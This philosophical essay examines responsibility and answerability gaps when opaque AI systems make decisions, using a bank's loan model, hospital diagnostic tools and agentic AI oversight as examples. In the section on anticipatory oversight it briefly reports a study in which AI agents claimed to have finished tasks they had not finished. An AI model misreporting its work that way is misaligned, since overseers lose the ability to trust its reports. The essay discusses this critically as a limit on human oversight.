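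When a chatbot appears to make a promise, many philosophers would assign the obligation to its owner, for whom it speaks as a proxy. Löhr thinks this does not work, because users cannot make sense of the conversation without treating the chatbot itself as having made the promise. If so, either chatbots do not really speak and people have no words for what they are doing, or people should broaden their concept of responsibility to include chatbots. Löhr prefers the second option.

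The first option has fewer drawbacks than Löhr suggests. Drivers who say the satnav wants them to turn left don't believe it wants anything, and they still understand each other. Broadening the concept would also do little to help the loan applicant. If the bank's chatbot promised to reconsider her file and nothing happened, she would need someone who could reopen it. The bank uses the chatbot to talk to its customers, which is a good reason to treat the promise as the bank's.

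### Stating the reasons in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Kiener and three colleagues, proposes that people who direct AI agents should state in advance what the agents are to pursue, and express it as reasons. In its main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, far too many for her to usefully check one by one. Each meeting the agent declines clashes with something else, but over a week most of the people it turns away are her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal on its own.

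The paper recommends that she write a "normative agenda" setting out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agenda must allow some reasons to outweigh others, so it cannot be just a list of fixed rules. For example, she may normally turn down journalists but make an exception for an old collaborator writing for a newspaper. Afterwards, she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda where it fell short.

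If a student complains, his teacher can defend her agenda or admit its faults, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request. If the agenda was reasonable and she checked the agent's work properly, she is strictly answerable but not to blame. If she never thought about her students or looked at the records, others may blame her. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda, the company that provided it must answer, and sometimes both she and the company are fully answerable for the same harm.

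The paper warns that people could do all this, writing agendas and filing reports, without controlling anything. Opacity is also a problem again when she inspects the records, because they have to show how the agent's actions relate to her reasons. The paper cites a study in which working agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The paper concludes that people should not use high-risk agents until they can oversee them in this way. The proposal may therefore rule out some opaque systems.

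It also covers only a single person in charge of one or more agents, and leaves institutions for later work. But a bank could borrow the idea. Before using the model, the bank's managers could write down that they want to lend to people who can afford to repay. High debts and missed payments would count against an applicant and a steady job would count in her favour, while the street she lives on would never count. A file with strong reasons on both sides would go to the loan officer, who could overrule the score.

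The officer could then tell the applicant what the bank had decided to consider and why, and she could dispute it. Her file would go to him because she has a steady job and has never missed a payment but took on a large debt last spring. He would have to weigh these facts himself. If he still refused her, he could explain why the debt mattered more than the job, which he could not do when he only compared her score with the cutoff.

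The agenda would do less for applicants whose files never reached him. A written rule that the street must not count does not stop a network trained on old loans from using it. The managers could check by rerunning a file with a different street to see whether the score changed. They would not need to look inside the network, but the test could miss other details that stand in for the street. If they never checked, the officer might assure an applicant in good faith that her address had played no part, when it was the reason her score was high.

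## The case that explanations are not owed, or cost too much

Written agendas, extra checks and models that staff can follow all cost money, and some of them may make a bank's predictions worse. Someone might think the bank should not bother with them for any of three reasons. The first is that the bank owes the applicant something other than an explanation. The second is that it owes her an explanation but has stronger reasons to use the most accurate model it can find. The third is that it doesn't matter much if nobody is responsible for her refusal. People often confuse these views, but someone can hold any one of them and reject the other two.

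### Consideration instead of explanation

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl think the bank owes the applicant due consideration. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, they argue that duties of transparency cannot ground a duty to avoid opaque systems, but duties of due consideration might.

A duty of transparency is a duty to share information. In the loan case, an officer who tells the applicant everything he knows about her score has fulfilled it, even if he knows almost nothing. To rule out the opaque model, we would need a further duty to have the information in the first place. Vredenburgh would say that this duty comes from the applicant's need to plan and to get mistakes corrected. But if she has moved abroad and will never deal with the bank again, she no longer has those needs, and the bank still treated her badly if it refused her without opening her file. It could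 also treat her badly while explaining itself fully, for example by telling her truthfully that it refuses everyone whose surname begins with W.

In both cases the bank fails her before anyone explains anything, because it does not give her application proper thought. We can build an argument on this:

1. Someone who makes an important decision about a person must take the relevant facts about her into account and keep irrelevant ones from counting.
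2. He does this only if he has good grounds to believe that whatever tipped the decision was relevant to it.
3. Someone who follows an opaque score may lack such grounds, because he does not know what tipped it.
4. So he may wrong her by relying on the score, even if she never asks why.

The bank will probably object to the second step. Four in ten past borrowers with scores like the applicant's failed to repay, and the bank may say that the scores' record of accuracy is reason enough. But that record shows only that the facts behind the scores tend to predict repayment. Her street may predict repayment very well and still be something a lender should not count. The bank would learn more about whether her street affected her score by rerunning her file with a different street than from another year of accurate predictions.

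If this argument is right, the bank cannot correct its mistake by writing a better letter, because the mistake was choosing a model that kept it from considering applicants properly. Answerability still matters, because the applicant can find out whether the bank considered her case only if somebody can tell her, and an officer who did consider it will have reasons to give.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the motives behind a right to explanation call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead. The bank could check whether its refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and change the model if they do. That might help far more people than individual explanations would. But a generally fair and accurate model could still be wrong about the applicant, and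 she could not learn this from figures about everyone else.

### Accuracy and the argument from medicine

Suppose an opaque tool finds 90 of every 100 tumours and a transparent one finds 85. A hospital that picks the transparent tool can explain its diagnoses better, but it will miss five more tumours in every hundred. The patients with those tumours would presumably have preferred the opaque tool. Some philosophers call it a "lethal prejudice" to favour simpler models without showing that their benefits outweigh such losses.

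These philosophers point out that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Aristotle noticed that someone who knows from experience that chicken is healthy may do more good than someone who knows only that lean meat is healthy. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. Doctors understand the body much less well, so a careful trial of a treatment is often more trustworthy than the theory behind it.

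Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. Their doctors could have given each of them a plausible explanation of why the supplements should help.

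These cases are a good reason to test treatments, but they do not show that doctors can treat patients without reasons. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it. Her patient has bipolar disorder, lithium has helped many people with that illness, and she found nothing in his history that would make it too dangerous for him.

A doctor using an opaque diagnostic tool can cite the tool's trials, but she cannot say what in this patient's scan points to cancer, so she lacks part of the case for treating him. Defenders of such tools reply that experienced doctors often cannot fully account for their own judgements either. How people and machines compare on this is an empirical question.

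Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

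Defenders of opaque models argue that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. They want regulators to restrict each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, and hospitals to compare it with ordinary care and keep auditing it. This is sensible, but somebody first has to notice the problem with asthma. Testers can find it without looking inside the network if they think to compare patients with and without asthma, but with a readable model they could find it without suspecting it first.

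The safeguards also allow a hospital to tell a patient which trials the tool passed, what it is for and why the hospital chose it over the alternatives. The argument from accuracy therefore affects what people should have to explain, but it does not excuse them from answering altogether.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge of lethal prejudice by noting that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This could matter even to someone who cares only about saving lives, because an accurate tool saves no lives if doctors don't use it. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. That seems right, since a doctor who makes the final decision can add her own reasons.

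The argument is weaker for the bank. A hospital and its patient both want the correct diagnosis, and a biopsy can often show whether the tool was right. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly measure how often it wrongly refuses someone. Much of the benefit of accuracy also goes to the bank, which loses less money on bad loans. The applicant might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate model whose refusals she could contest.

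### How rare a gap in blame may be

Other critics doubt that missing responsibility is much of a problem. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say when they occur and why they matter. According to Da Silva, Königs holds that a gap exists only if nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous system did or for the consequences, and the system's autonomy is the reason. Königs adds that the bad outcome must not be due to carelessness or malice.

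These conditions exclude many cases. The bank's managers were careless if they never tested the model for bias, and the firm that built it is to blame if it hid a serious fault. Where a gap does remain, Königs thinks the main worries about it are mistaken, both about its consequences and that using autonomous weapons would violate the moral rules of war.

Carelessness and malice matter most when people are looking for someone to blame. Suppose the bank tested its model thoroughly and the model still gave the applicant far too high a score. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, and that is no more a gap than it would be after a hurricane. But the applicant can still want to know what happened, and she has more reason to ask the bank than a hurricane victim has to ask anyone. Da Silva replies that gaps in answerability may arise even if gaps in blame are illusory. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful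 Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, similarly rejects a gap in culpability but accepts one in accountability, which is Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's word for explaining one's conduct.

Da Silva's reply shows only that an answerability gap is possible. If Kiener is right, the managers and engineers are answerable even though they are blameless, so the applicant has many people to ask. Königs may therefore be right that gaps are rare, but he needs a separate argument to show that answerability gaps are rare.

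### Letting machines make tragic choices

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He is concerned with choices that cannot satisfy every obligation. A doctor may have time to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Even if she has good reasons for her choice, she may always feel that she failed the other patient.

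Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing this to a conflict between desires. Someone who believes he married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, drops the belief. But someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still wish he had seen New York.

People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choice isn't tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the result. Passing it on may only move the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Danaher assumes that present-day machines do not suffer this way. A hospital could therefore spare its staff distress by handing a machine some of its hardest choices, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. He would allow this only for tragic choices and reliable systems,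 and he warns that people who delegate too much may get worse at making moral decisions.

Danaher also argues that an opaque system may be better because nobody has to spell out the trade-offs between values. Some researchers hope that algorithms will force institutions to state these trade-offs exactly, but he replies that this can make a tragic choice harder to bear.

But the relief goes to the doctor, and the family of the patient who died may be left without an answer. Danaher's discussion of lotteries shows why. If three sailors on a sinking raft draw lots to decide who goes overboard, the loser knows why he lost. Their claims were equal, so they left it to chance. Danaher prefers a machine to a lottery when the claims are less evenly balanced and somebody has to weigh them. In those cases, some considerations put one patient ahead of another, and the family could reasonably want to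 know whether age or disability was among them.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher disagrees, and compares delegation to arbitration. If two farmers cannot agree how to share a field and ask an arbitrator to divide it, they are responsible for going to him but not for where he draws the line. This is a fair point about blame, but the farmers can ask the arbitrator why he drew the line there, while managers who use an opaque machine may have nobody who can explain its decision.

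Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) warn of "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their responsibility by enlisting a technology and letting it forestall demands for an account. Danaher answers that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, nothing of value is lost. He accepts that some people would abuse this excuse, so he wants institutions to discuss openly, before delegating a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether delegating it is worthwhile. The hospital would then still have to answer for delegating the choice. The bank could not use the excuse for an ordinary refusal, because that involves no tragic choice.

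### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) see some value in responsibility gaps even where nobody faces a tragic choice. They imagine a government that can let either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. The officials and the system are equally accurate and make the same kinds of errors, so people in need will miss out equally often. But when officials make the errors, some of them will be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them too.

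Munch and colleagues think that doing wrong makes a person's life go worse even without blame, punishment or guilt. Suppose your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, both die in a fight that one of them wrongfully started, and only you will ever see the evidence of which one started it. You would still hope it was not Anna.

This argument also covers people whose wrongdoing does not trouble them. In another example, two racists in a personnel department reject Black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Munch and colleagues think both would have better lives if an AI system took over their work. The applicants might benefit much more than either of them, but not if the company trained the system on the pair's past decisions. In that case, the system could keep rejecting Black applicants, who would have a harder time finding anyone to confront.

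One objection is that automation also deprives people of the chance to do right. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrong can matter more. Imagine that a correct decision about a job applicant earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Someone who judges two applicants correctly gets 20 points. So does someone who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice, yet most of us would rather be the first person. Munch and colleagues conclude only that sparing people from wrongdoing is *a* reason to automate, which other reasons may outweigh.

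One of those other reasons, which they mention themselves, is that victims may need somebody to explain why an error happened. Their argument gives little reason to spare officials from explaining. The harms they describe come from doing wrong and from the blame, punishment and guilt that may follow, and an official who made an honest mistake can explain it without suffering any of those harms. If officials don't explain, the people who missed out on aid could lose their best chance of an answer.

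### Answers without blame

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that AI does not threaten what is worth having in our practices of holding people responsible. Blame is supposed to make people behave better, but it can also make them hide their mistakes. In an example Gogoshin takes from the philosopher Bruce Waller, Toyota once blamed individual workers for faults on the assembly line and fired them. The workers hid small problems until they became big ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company then began to treat faults as problems with the whole system and to value workers who reported them, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. Toyota's improvement may have had other causes, but it is plausible that frightened workers report fewer faults.

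Gogoshin wants people to take control of an AI system before anyone uses it. Those with a legitimate stake in the system would have to agree to its use, knowing what it does, how often it fails and how serious its errors can be. They would then share responsibility for it and treat its mistakes as chances to improve it. At the bank, this would presumably mean giving future borrowers a say in which model it uses. That could prevent some bad refusals, but a borrower who had agreed to the model could still ask why it gave her a high score.

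Gogoshin mainly argues against the idea that people can deserve blame simply for what they did, whether or not blaming them does any good. Gogoshin accepts that people can be answerable even if we doubt that they deserve blame in this sense, and that people care whether others answer for their actions, as when a patient asks a doctor about a diagnosis.

Doing without blame may even require more answers. Toyota could fix its faults only once workers were willing to say what had gone wrong. When an AI system is opaque, staff who are willing to report the cause of an error may be unable to find it. But they could still be open about their own part in it. A loan officer who did not fear for his job might tell the applicant that he had doubted her score and followed it anyway.

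## Whether a person who cannot give reasons is still answerable

The officer cannot tell the applicant what made her score high, however frank he is. Some philosophers think it makes no sense to demand reasons from someone who has none to give. Others think he may have to answer anyway, and that "I don't know" is just a poor answer. They disagree partly because people use "he has to answer" to mean several different things.

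### Being open to a question, owing a reply and having one

A person is *open to the question* if it makes sense to ask him to justify what he did. He *owes a reply* if someone is entitled to one from him. He is *able to reply* if he can truthfully give his reasons, and he *replies well* if those reasons justify what he did or at least excuse it.

Suppose the man behind the applicant in the queue asks why the officer turned her away. The question makes sense, because the officer had reasons, but he doesn't owe this man an explanation. Duff (2009), in *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal*, gives the example of a doctor who must answer to her patients and colleagues for the treatments she prescribes, but can tell an acquaintance who asks that they are none of his business. Duff would say that she is not answerable to the acquaintance, because he thinks people are always responsible *to*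 somebody in particular. On Smith's definition, she is answerable for the treatment, but the acquaintance has no standing to demand her reasons.

If the applicant asks what in her file counted against her and is entitled to know, the officer seems to owe her an answer he cannot give. Many philosophers deny that this can happen, because they think nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

The officer may also be able to give her a true reason that does not justify the refusal. For example, he may have followed the score without opening her file because he wanted to get to lunch.

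Kiener thinks that if everyone already knows the lorry driver was careful, it may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener concludes that a person can be answerable without being able to give a detailed explanation. But the parents already know what happened to their child. If the officer told the applicant only that he had done his best, she would still not know whether anything had gone wrong in her case.

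### Smith and Shoemaker on conduct without reasons

Smith holds that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgement of what matters. She draws on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), though she notes that Scanlon has since stopped tying moral criticism to an implied demand for justification. Her view covers more than deliberate choices, because what people fear, notice or forget to do usually reflects what they think is important. An officer who never thinks to consider anything beyond a score is therefore answerable for that too. Smith requires only that he had reasons and that others can reasonably expect him to defend them, even if he didn't think about them at the time or can't remember them now.

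On this view, the officer is clearly answerable for refusing the applicant. But he is not answerable for the weight the model gave to her debts, because that weight does not reflect his judgement. This would still be true if an engineer explained the weighting to him the following week, so his ignorance is not what excuses him.

Shoemaker thinks the ability to give reasons matters to whether a person is answerable. He argues that a demand for justification is a form of communication, so it has a point only if the person can respond to it. He therefore thinks a serial killer's mother who has no reasons to offer for caring about her son is not answerable for her care, although it is attributable to her. He says the same of a woman who still cares about a former husband who treated her horribly.

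Smith doubts that the mother has no reasons. If she had given her son up for adoption at birth and never seen him again, she presumably would not care about him in this way. Her care seems to depend on their years together, and she may see those years as a reason to care about him, even if his crimes outweigh it. Shoemaker could reply that those years only *cause* her to care. Smith admits that examples like this cannot settle the matter.

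Smith therefore also argues that without answerability there is no responsibility. We might call Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, then learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. We would take the word back, even though his disorder explains his behaviour at least as well as the mother's devotion explains hers. Smith thinks we would take it back because we no longer regard him as answerable.

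The example is persuasive, but it raises a problem for Smith's own view, as she acknowledges. Joe's fear of contamination seems to reflect a judgement that the hospital is dangerous, and he might be able to say so. Smith only sketches how she would explain why such judgements do not count. Still, the case suggests that being able to state a reason is not enough to make someone answerable.

Smith and Shoemaker also disagree about blame. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, despite her hints. In another, he has several affairs. Shoemaker thinks George is only answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that George is answerable for both and that the affairs are simply much worse. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, also doubts that Shoemaker can separate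 the forms of responsibility by the abilities he thinks each requires.

If Smith is right, an officer who is not answerable for something is not morally responsible for it in any way, but if Shoemaker is right, it could still show that he is lazy or callous.

### What "I don't know" admits

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) is largely about the question "Why?" in the sense of what someone was aiming at or what good he saw in an action. A person can refuse this question by saying he did not realise he was doing the thing. But someone who is doodling and says "for no particular reason" has accepted the question, just as "none" is a good reply when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. Anscombe thinks people who say "I don't know why I did it" do not refuse the question either.

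In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) uses this idea against Shoemaker. A petty thief who is caught and asked why he stole may say "I don't know" or "I just felt like it". He does not deny that he was stealing, and he accepts that people may ask him to justify it. He is therefore answerable even though he has no answer. By contrast, a woman who took someone else's coat can refuse the question if she thought the coat was hers.

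Hubbs thinks there is a point in asking the thief "Why?" because people sometimes ask this to get someone to defend or disavow what he did, as well as to get information. If he is still doing it, he can stop, and if it is too late for that, he can admit he was wrong. The killer's mother can likewise admit that her care is unjustified, even if she cannot stop caring.

A defender of Shoemaker might say that the thief could have controlled himself and the mother cannot. Hubbs replies that this assumes responsibility depends on control, which Smith and Scanlon deny. That is a fair defence of their consistency, but it offers little reason to give up the view that control matters. A better reason comes from another of Hubbs's examples, a man who knows that his racist attitudes have no basis but goes on insulting people because of them. It would be strange if he were excused from answering for the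 insults because he could not defend them.

What the officer admits by saying "I don't know" depends on what the applicant asks:

- **"Why did you refuse me?"** If he says "I don't know, I just did", he is like the thief. In fact he has an answer, which is that he followed the score.
- **"Why was my score so high?"** This is not a question about anything he did. "I don't know" admits no more here than it would if she had asked him why the trains were late.
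- **"Why did you count my street against me?"** He can refuse this question, because he did not know that he was doing so.

Hubbs discusses a similar case of Anscombe's, in which a man pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned it. Nobody can ask him to justify pumping poison, but people may be able to ask him to justify his ignorance. The officer is in a worse position because he knows that he cannot see what counts against the people he turns away, whereas the man may have had no reason to suspect the water. If the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me on grounds you couldn't see?", the officer cannot say that he was unaware of doing so.

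Unlike the thief, the officer can also reverse the decision. But he is less able to disavow it in the way Hubbs describes. The thief knows that he had no justification, while the officer doesn't know whether the refusal was right and can honestly admit only that he cannot show that it was.

### Whether inability is fatal

According to Gardner in *The Mark of Responsibility*, to be responsible in the most basic sense is to be able to explain oneself by offering justifications and excuses. A person must have this ability both when he acts and when others later ask about it, and he must be able to give the reasons he really had, not ones he has invented since.

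Gardner illustrates the importance of being able to explain oneself with English cases from the early 1990s, in which women had killed men who abused them. Some of these women could have avoided a murder conviction by pleading diminished responsibility, on the ground that years of abuse had left them with a disordered personality. Their campaigners wanted them to be able to plead provocation instead, although it was harder to establish. Gardner thinks this is because a woman who pleads provocation gives an account of herself, by arguing that she had good reason to be so angry, while a woman who pleads diminished responsibility gives up part of her claim to be someone who can explain herself.

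If responsibility is an ability, people who lack it are not responsible, but the officer has it. Gardner also describes someone who wanders onto the set of an action film, thinks he is under attack and injures an actor. That person has no justification, but he can explain why his mistake was reasonable. The officer can do the same if he had good grounds to trust a score that turned out to be wrong. His ignorance may give him an excuse, and he would exercise the ability by offering it.

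Forgetting is a harder case. Suppose the officer refused someone in March without using any model, made no notes, and by June cannot remember why. Smith would still call him answerable, since he had reasons at the time. For Gardner, it depends on whether the officer must be able to explain this particular refusal, which he no longer can, or only to explain himself in general, which he still can. Gardner thinks a person with delusions can be responsible for one action and not for another at the same time, so the general ability is not always enough. But the officer, unlike someone with a delusion, acted for ordinary reasons and has since forgotten them. If forgetting ended his responsibility, he could escape it by never keeping notes.

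Being able to explain oneself does not create a duty to do so. Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, points out that a person can owe someone the use of an ability but not the ability itself, and that it takes further argument to show who is entitled to an explanation. Gardner is wary of assuming that anyone is, because people also demand explanations to bully others and wear down their confidence, as the man in the queue might be doing.

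### Having to answer and being liable

Duff distinguishes having to answer for something from being *liable* for it, which means being open to blame or conviction. On his account, a person who has to answer for something but has no answer can become liable for it. In a perjury trial, the defendant has nothing to answer for until the prosecution proves that she said something under oath that she did not believe. She must then offer a defence, such as that someone had threatened her, and the court may convict her if she has none.

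Duff thinks some kinds of inability to answer do not count against a defendant. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, he says a defendant must be fit to stand trial, which includes understanding the charge and having some grasp of what would count as an answer to it. If she cannot do this, the court may not convict her, even if she was fully responsible when she committed the crime. But a defendant who understands these things and has no defence can still be convicted.

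Duff also lists ways a person can deny having to answer for a broken window: she had nothing to do with it, she saw a youth about to throw the stone but had no responsibility to stop him, or the window was her own and nobody else's business. The officer cannot use any of these denials when the applicant asks why he refused her, and Duff does not include "I don't know" among them.

Duarte D'Almeida argues in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* that Duff's account misdescribes how criminal law separates offences from defences. Even if that is right, outside the courts we can still ask people to explain themselves before deciding whether to blame them.

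A more serious worry is that it may be unfair to hold a missing answer against the officer. The perjury defendant is well placed to know whether anyone threatened her, and the officer is equally well placed to say why he relied on the score. If he will not say, the applicant may reasonably think badly of him. But he has no special access to what made the score high, so it would be unfair to blame him just because he cannot tell her that, unless his ignorance is his own fault.

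### The argument that nobody can owe the impossible

The argument that Lang and colleagues relied on in the hospital case applies to the bank too:

1. People have a duty to do something only if they can do it.
2. Nobody at the bank can say why the applicant's score was high.
3. So nobody at the bank has a duty to tell her.

Even if this argument succeeds, it concerns only the duty to answer one question, so it does not show that nobody is answerable. The officer would still have to say why he followed the score. To conclude that she cannot even ask about the score, we would need to add something like Shoemaker's claim that a demand nobody can meet is pointless.

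The bank would probably not accept from its own borrowers the principle that people owe only what they can provide. A man who loses his job and cannot make this month's payment still owes the money. Defenders of the principle can reply that he does nothing wrong by missing the payment and only has to pay once he can. That seems sensible for explanations too. The officer does not wrong the applicant today by failing to explain her score, but if an engineer works out the cause next month, the bank should tell her. In the meantime, the officer can admit that he does not know, pass her question on and look at her file again.

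The inability to give reasons may also be somebody's fault. Suppose a man promises to drive a friend to hospital at eight but is drunk by seven. He should not drive, so perhaps he no longer has a duty to, but his friend can still complain that he got drunk. Similarly, the applicant can complain that the bank made itself unable to explain her score when it chose the model.

This reply depends on the bank having a duty to remain able to explain its decisions. Duff notes that parents in England are responsible for a child's truancy only because it was already their job to get the child to school. Similarly, we can hold someone responsible for being unable to explain a score only if it was already his job to make sure somebody could. That was probably not the officer's job, since he did not choose the model. It was more plausibly the managers' job, so they failed the applicant more than he did.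 The officer shares the fault if he could have sent her file to someone with more authority and did not bother.

Nobody has a general duty to stay able to explain everything. A friend who recommends a film need not keep a record of why. The duty is much more plausible when an institution decides who gets loans, jobs or medical treatment, and some laws already impose it. Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments support a duty on the institution better than a duty on the officer, because both are mainly about how institutions should set up their decisions before anyone asks for an explanation. Other considerations can still outweigh the institution's duty. For example, a hospital may do nothing wrong if it gives up some ability to explain so that it can find many more tumours.

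### When a missing answer is a gap

If the officer knows that the applicant's debts raised her score but doesn't tell her when she asks, he breaches his duty to give reasons. If nobody knows what raised her score, but the managers could have bought a model that staff could understand and that predicted almost as well, the managers breached a duty before she applied. In the second case the managers failed her, though it may look to her like a responsibility gap because she gets no answer and nobody she meets is to blame.

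The opacity might also have been unavoidable. Suppose the opaque model made far fewer mistakes than either the officers deciding by themselves or any model the staff could understand, and the managers tested it thoroughly before they used it. Then nobody has breached a duty. The managers can explain why they chose the model, and the officer can explain why he followed it, but nobody can explain why her debt counted for more than her steady job.

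An officer used to weigh the considerations in a case himself. He might have done it badly, and if the person affected had asked him for a reason, he might only have said that something about her file bothered him. He would still have been answerable, because the weighing reflected his judgement. With an AI system, the weighing reflects nobody's judgement, so on Smith's view nobody is answerable for it, even if an engineer later manages to explain every step.

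Whether this is a gap depends on what the bank owed her. If it owed her a person's judgement about her case, there is a gap, although she can still ask the managers why they thought a model could replace that judgement. If it owed her only a decision by a reliable method that ignored irrelevant facts, there need not be a gap. Kiener would add that if the model discriminated against her, the people who built and used it are strictly answerable for the discrimination, even if it did not reflect their judgement.

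A gap in answerability would be more complete if nobody had made a decision at all. Suppose an unforeseeable fault makes the bank's computers send out hundreds of refusals overnight. On Smith's view, nobody is answerable for those refusals, because they reflect nobody's judgement. Once a manager discovers them the next morning and has to decide whether to let them stand, the applicants have someone to ask for reasons.

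## Which facts must be explainable before anyone can answer

The manager who finds hundreds of accidental refusals can tell the applicants why he let them stand, even if nobody ever finds the fault that sent them out. Whether that answers the applicants depends on what they wanted to know. Da Silva holds that someone can fill a gap in answerability only if the circumstances are explainable, and this could mean at least three things:

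- why the system produced this output for this person
- why someone relied on the system and acted on its output
- how the harm came about, through whatever mixture of machines, people and accidents.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool reports a tumour in a man's lung, and a surgeon removes part of the lung, which turns out to be healthy. If a technician filed another patient's scan under the man's name, the hospital can fully explain the harm without knowing how the tool analyses scans. The tool may have correctly identified a tumour in the scan it was given. In a different case, an engineer might work out exactly why the tool mistook an old scar for a tumour, but the patient would still not know why the surgeon operated without a biopsy.

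### What each demand requires

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs at least a partial explanation of the output. Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her opioids, needed to know that the program had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, but not how it combined them with the rest of her record. Someone who objects to a machine deciding their case at all needs to hear why the organisation relied on it. After an accident, people usually want to know how the harm came about and whether it will happen again.

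Kiener contrasts an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of what happened, with someone who answers for what he did. An engineer who explains the output is closer to the eyewitness, unless she is also defending something she did herself. The loan officer answers by defending his reliance on the score. He may need the engineer's explanation to do this well, because he can hardly defend a refusal if he cannot say whether the applicant's street caused it.

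A result can also lack a reason even when nothing about it is hidden. Da Silva discusses a case of Philip Pettit's in which a university gives a scholar tenure only if she is excellent on every criterion. Each committee member thinks she falls short on one criterion and votes against her, but they disagree about which one. If they had voted on the criteria separately, she would have passed them all. Each member can explain his own vote, but there is no answer if she asks which criterion the committee found she had failed. The members can still tell her why they vote on the overall result instead of on each criterion, and she may reasonably think they should stop voting that way.

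### Eighty out of a hundred

Suppose a bank tests a model by lending to everyone for a year. Of every 100 applicants the model would have refused, 80 default and 20 repay. If each repaid loan earns £1,000 and each default costs £5,000, lending to all 100 earns the bank £20,000 and costs it £400,000. The bank therefore has a very good reason to use the model, because it is usually right.

The next year, the bank refuses Omar and 99 other people, and sends them all the same letter, which says that the model is usually right. Omar would have received this letter whether or not he would have repaid, so it can't help him find out whether the model was wrong about him. Going by the bank's test, there is still a one in five chance that he would have repaid.

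Now suppose the bank can add that a large debt counted against him. Omar paid off that debt in the spring, but the bank's records still show it. Suppose too that 15 of the 20 people who would have repaid have a mistake like this in their files, compared with only 5 of the 80 who would not. Of the 20 people who find such a mistake, 15 would have repaid, so Omar's chance of being someone who would have repaid rises from 20% to 75%. Of the 80 who check and find no mistake, only 5 would have repaid, about 6%, so the model was very probably right about them.

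A more accurate model would not make the letter more informative in this way. If 99 of every 100 people the model refused would have defaulted, the bank would have a stronger reason to follow it and fewer people would have grounds for complaint, but the one person who would have repaid would still have nothing to check.

Every reason for refusing a loan is a generalisation, as the bank might object. Large debts count against people only because many people with large debts default, and some do not. No explanation could establish for certain whether Omar would have repaid. But if the bank gave his debts as the reason, he would have something he could check, dispute or change. All he can learn about himself from the bank's letter is that the model refused him.

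### When everyone can get the same answer

A clinic screens people for a rare cancer and calls back everyone who tests positive. Of every 100 people it calls back, 80 are healthy. It tells all of them that false alarms are common and that they need a biopsy. The clinic's answer is good and the bank's letter was poor, even though the test was wrong about most of the people called back and the bank's model was right about most applicants. The clinic's answer is good because the clinic has not yet concluded anything about anyone, and the biopsy will show each person whether the alarm was false. The same answer would not be enough in Da Silva's False Positives case, where there are no specialists to do a second test and patients have to treat the tool's result as the diagnosis.

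A lottery is different because there is nothing further to find out. If a school draws lots for 20 places among 100 children with equal claims, "her number didn't come up" fully explains why a child missed out. Nobody can trace how the balls tumbled, which is an advantage because anyone who could predict the draw could rig it. The child's parents may still ask why the school chose a lottery and whether it was fair, but these questions are about the school's reliance on the draw, and the school can answer them.

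A hospital cannot give this answer if its system compares patients. In another of Da Silva's cases, an AI tool recommends which of two patients should go without care, and hospital policy is to follow the recommendation. Neither patient will die or suffer terribly, and most healthcare providers would accept the recommendation. Their agreement shows that it was reasonable, but the patient who lost out cannot learn from that agreement why the other patient came first.

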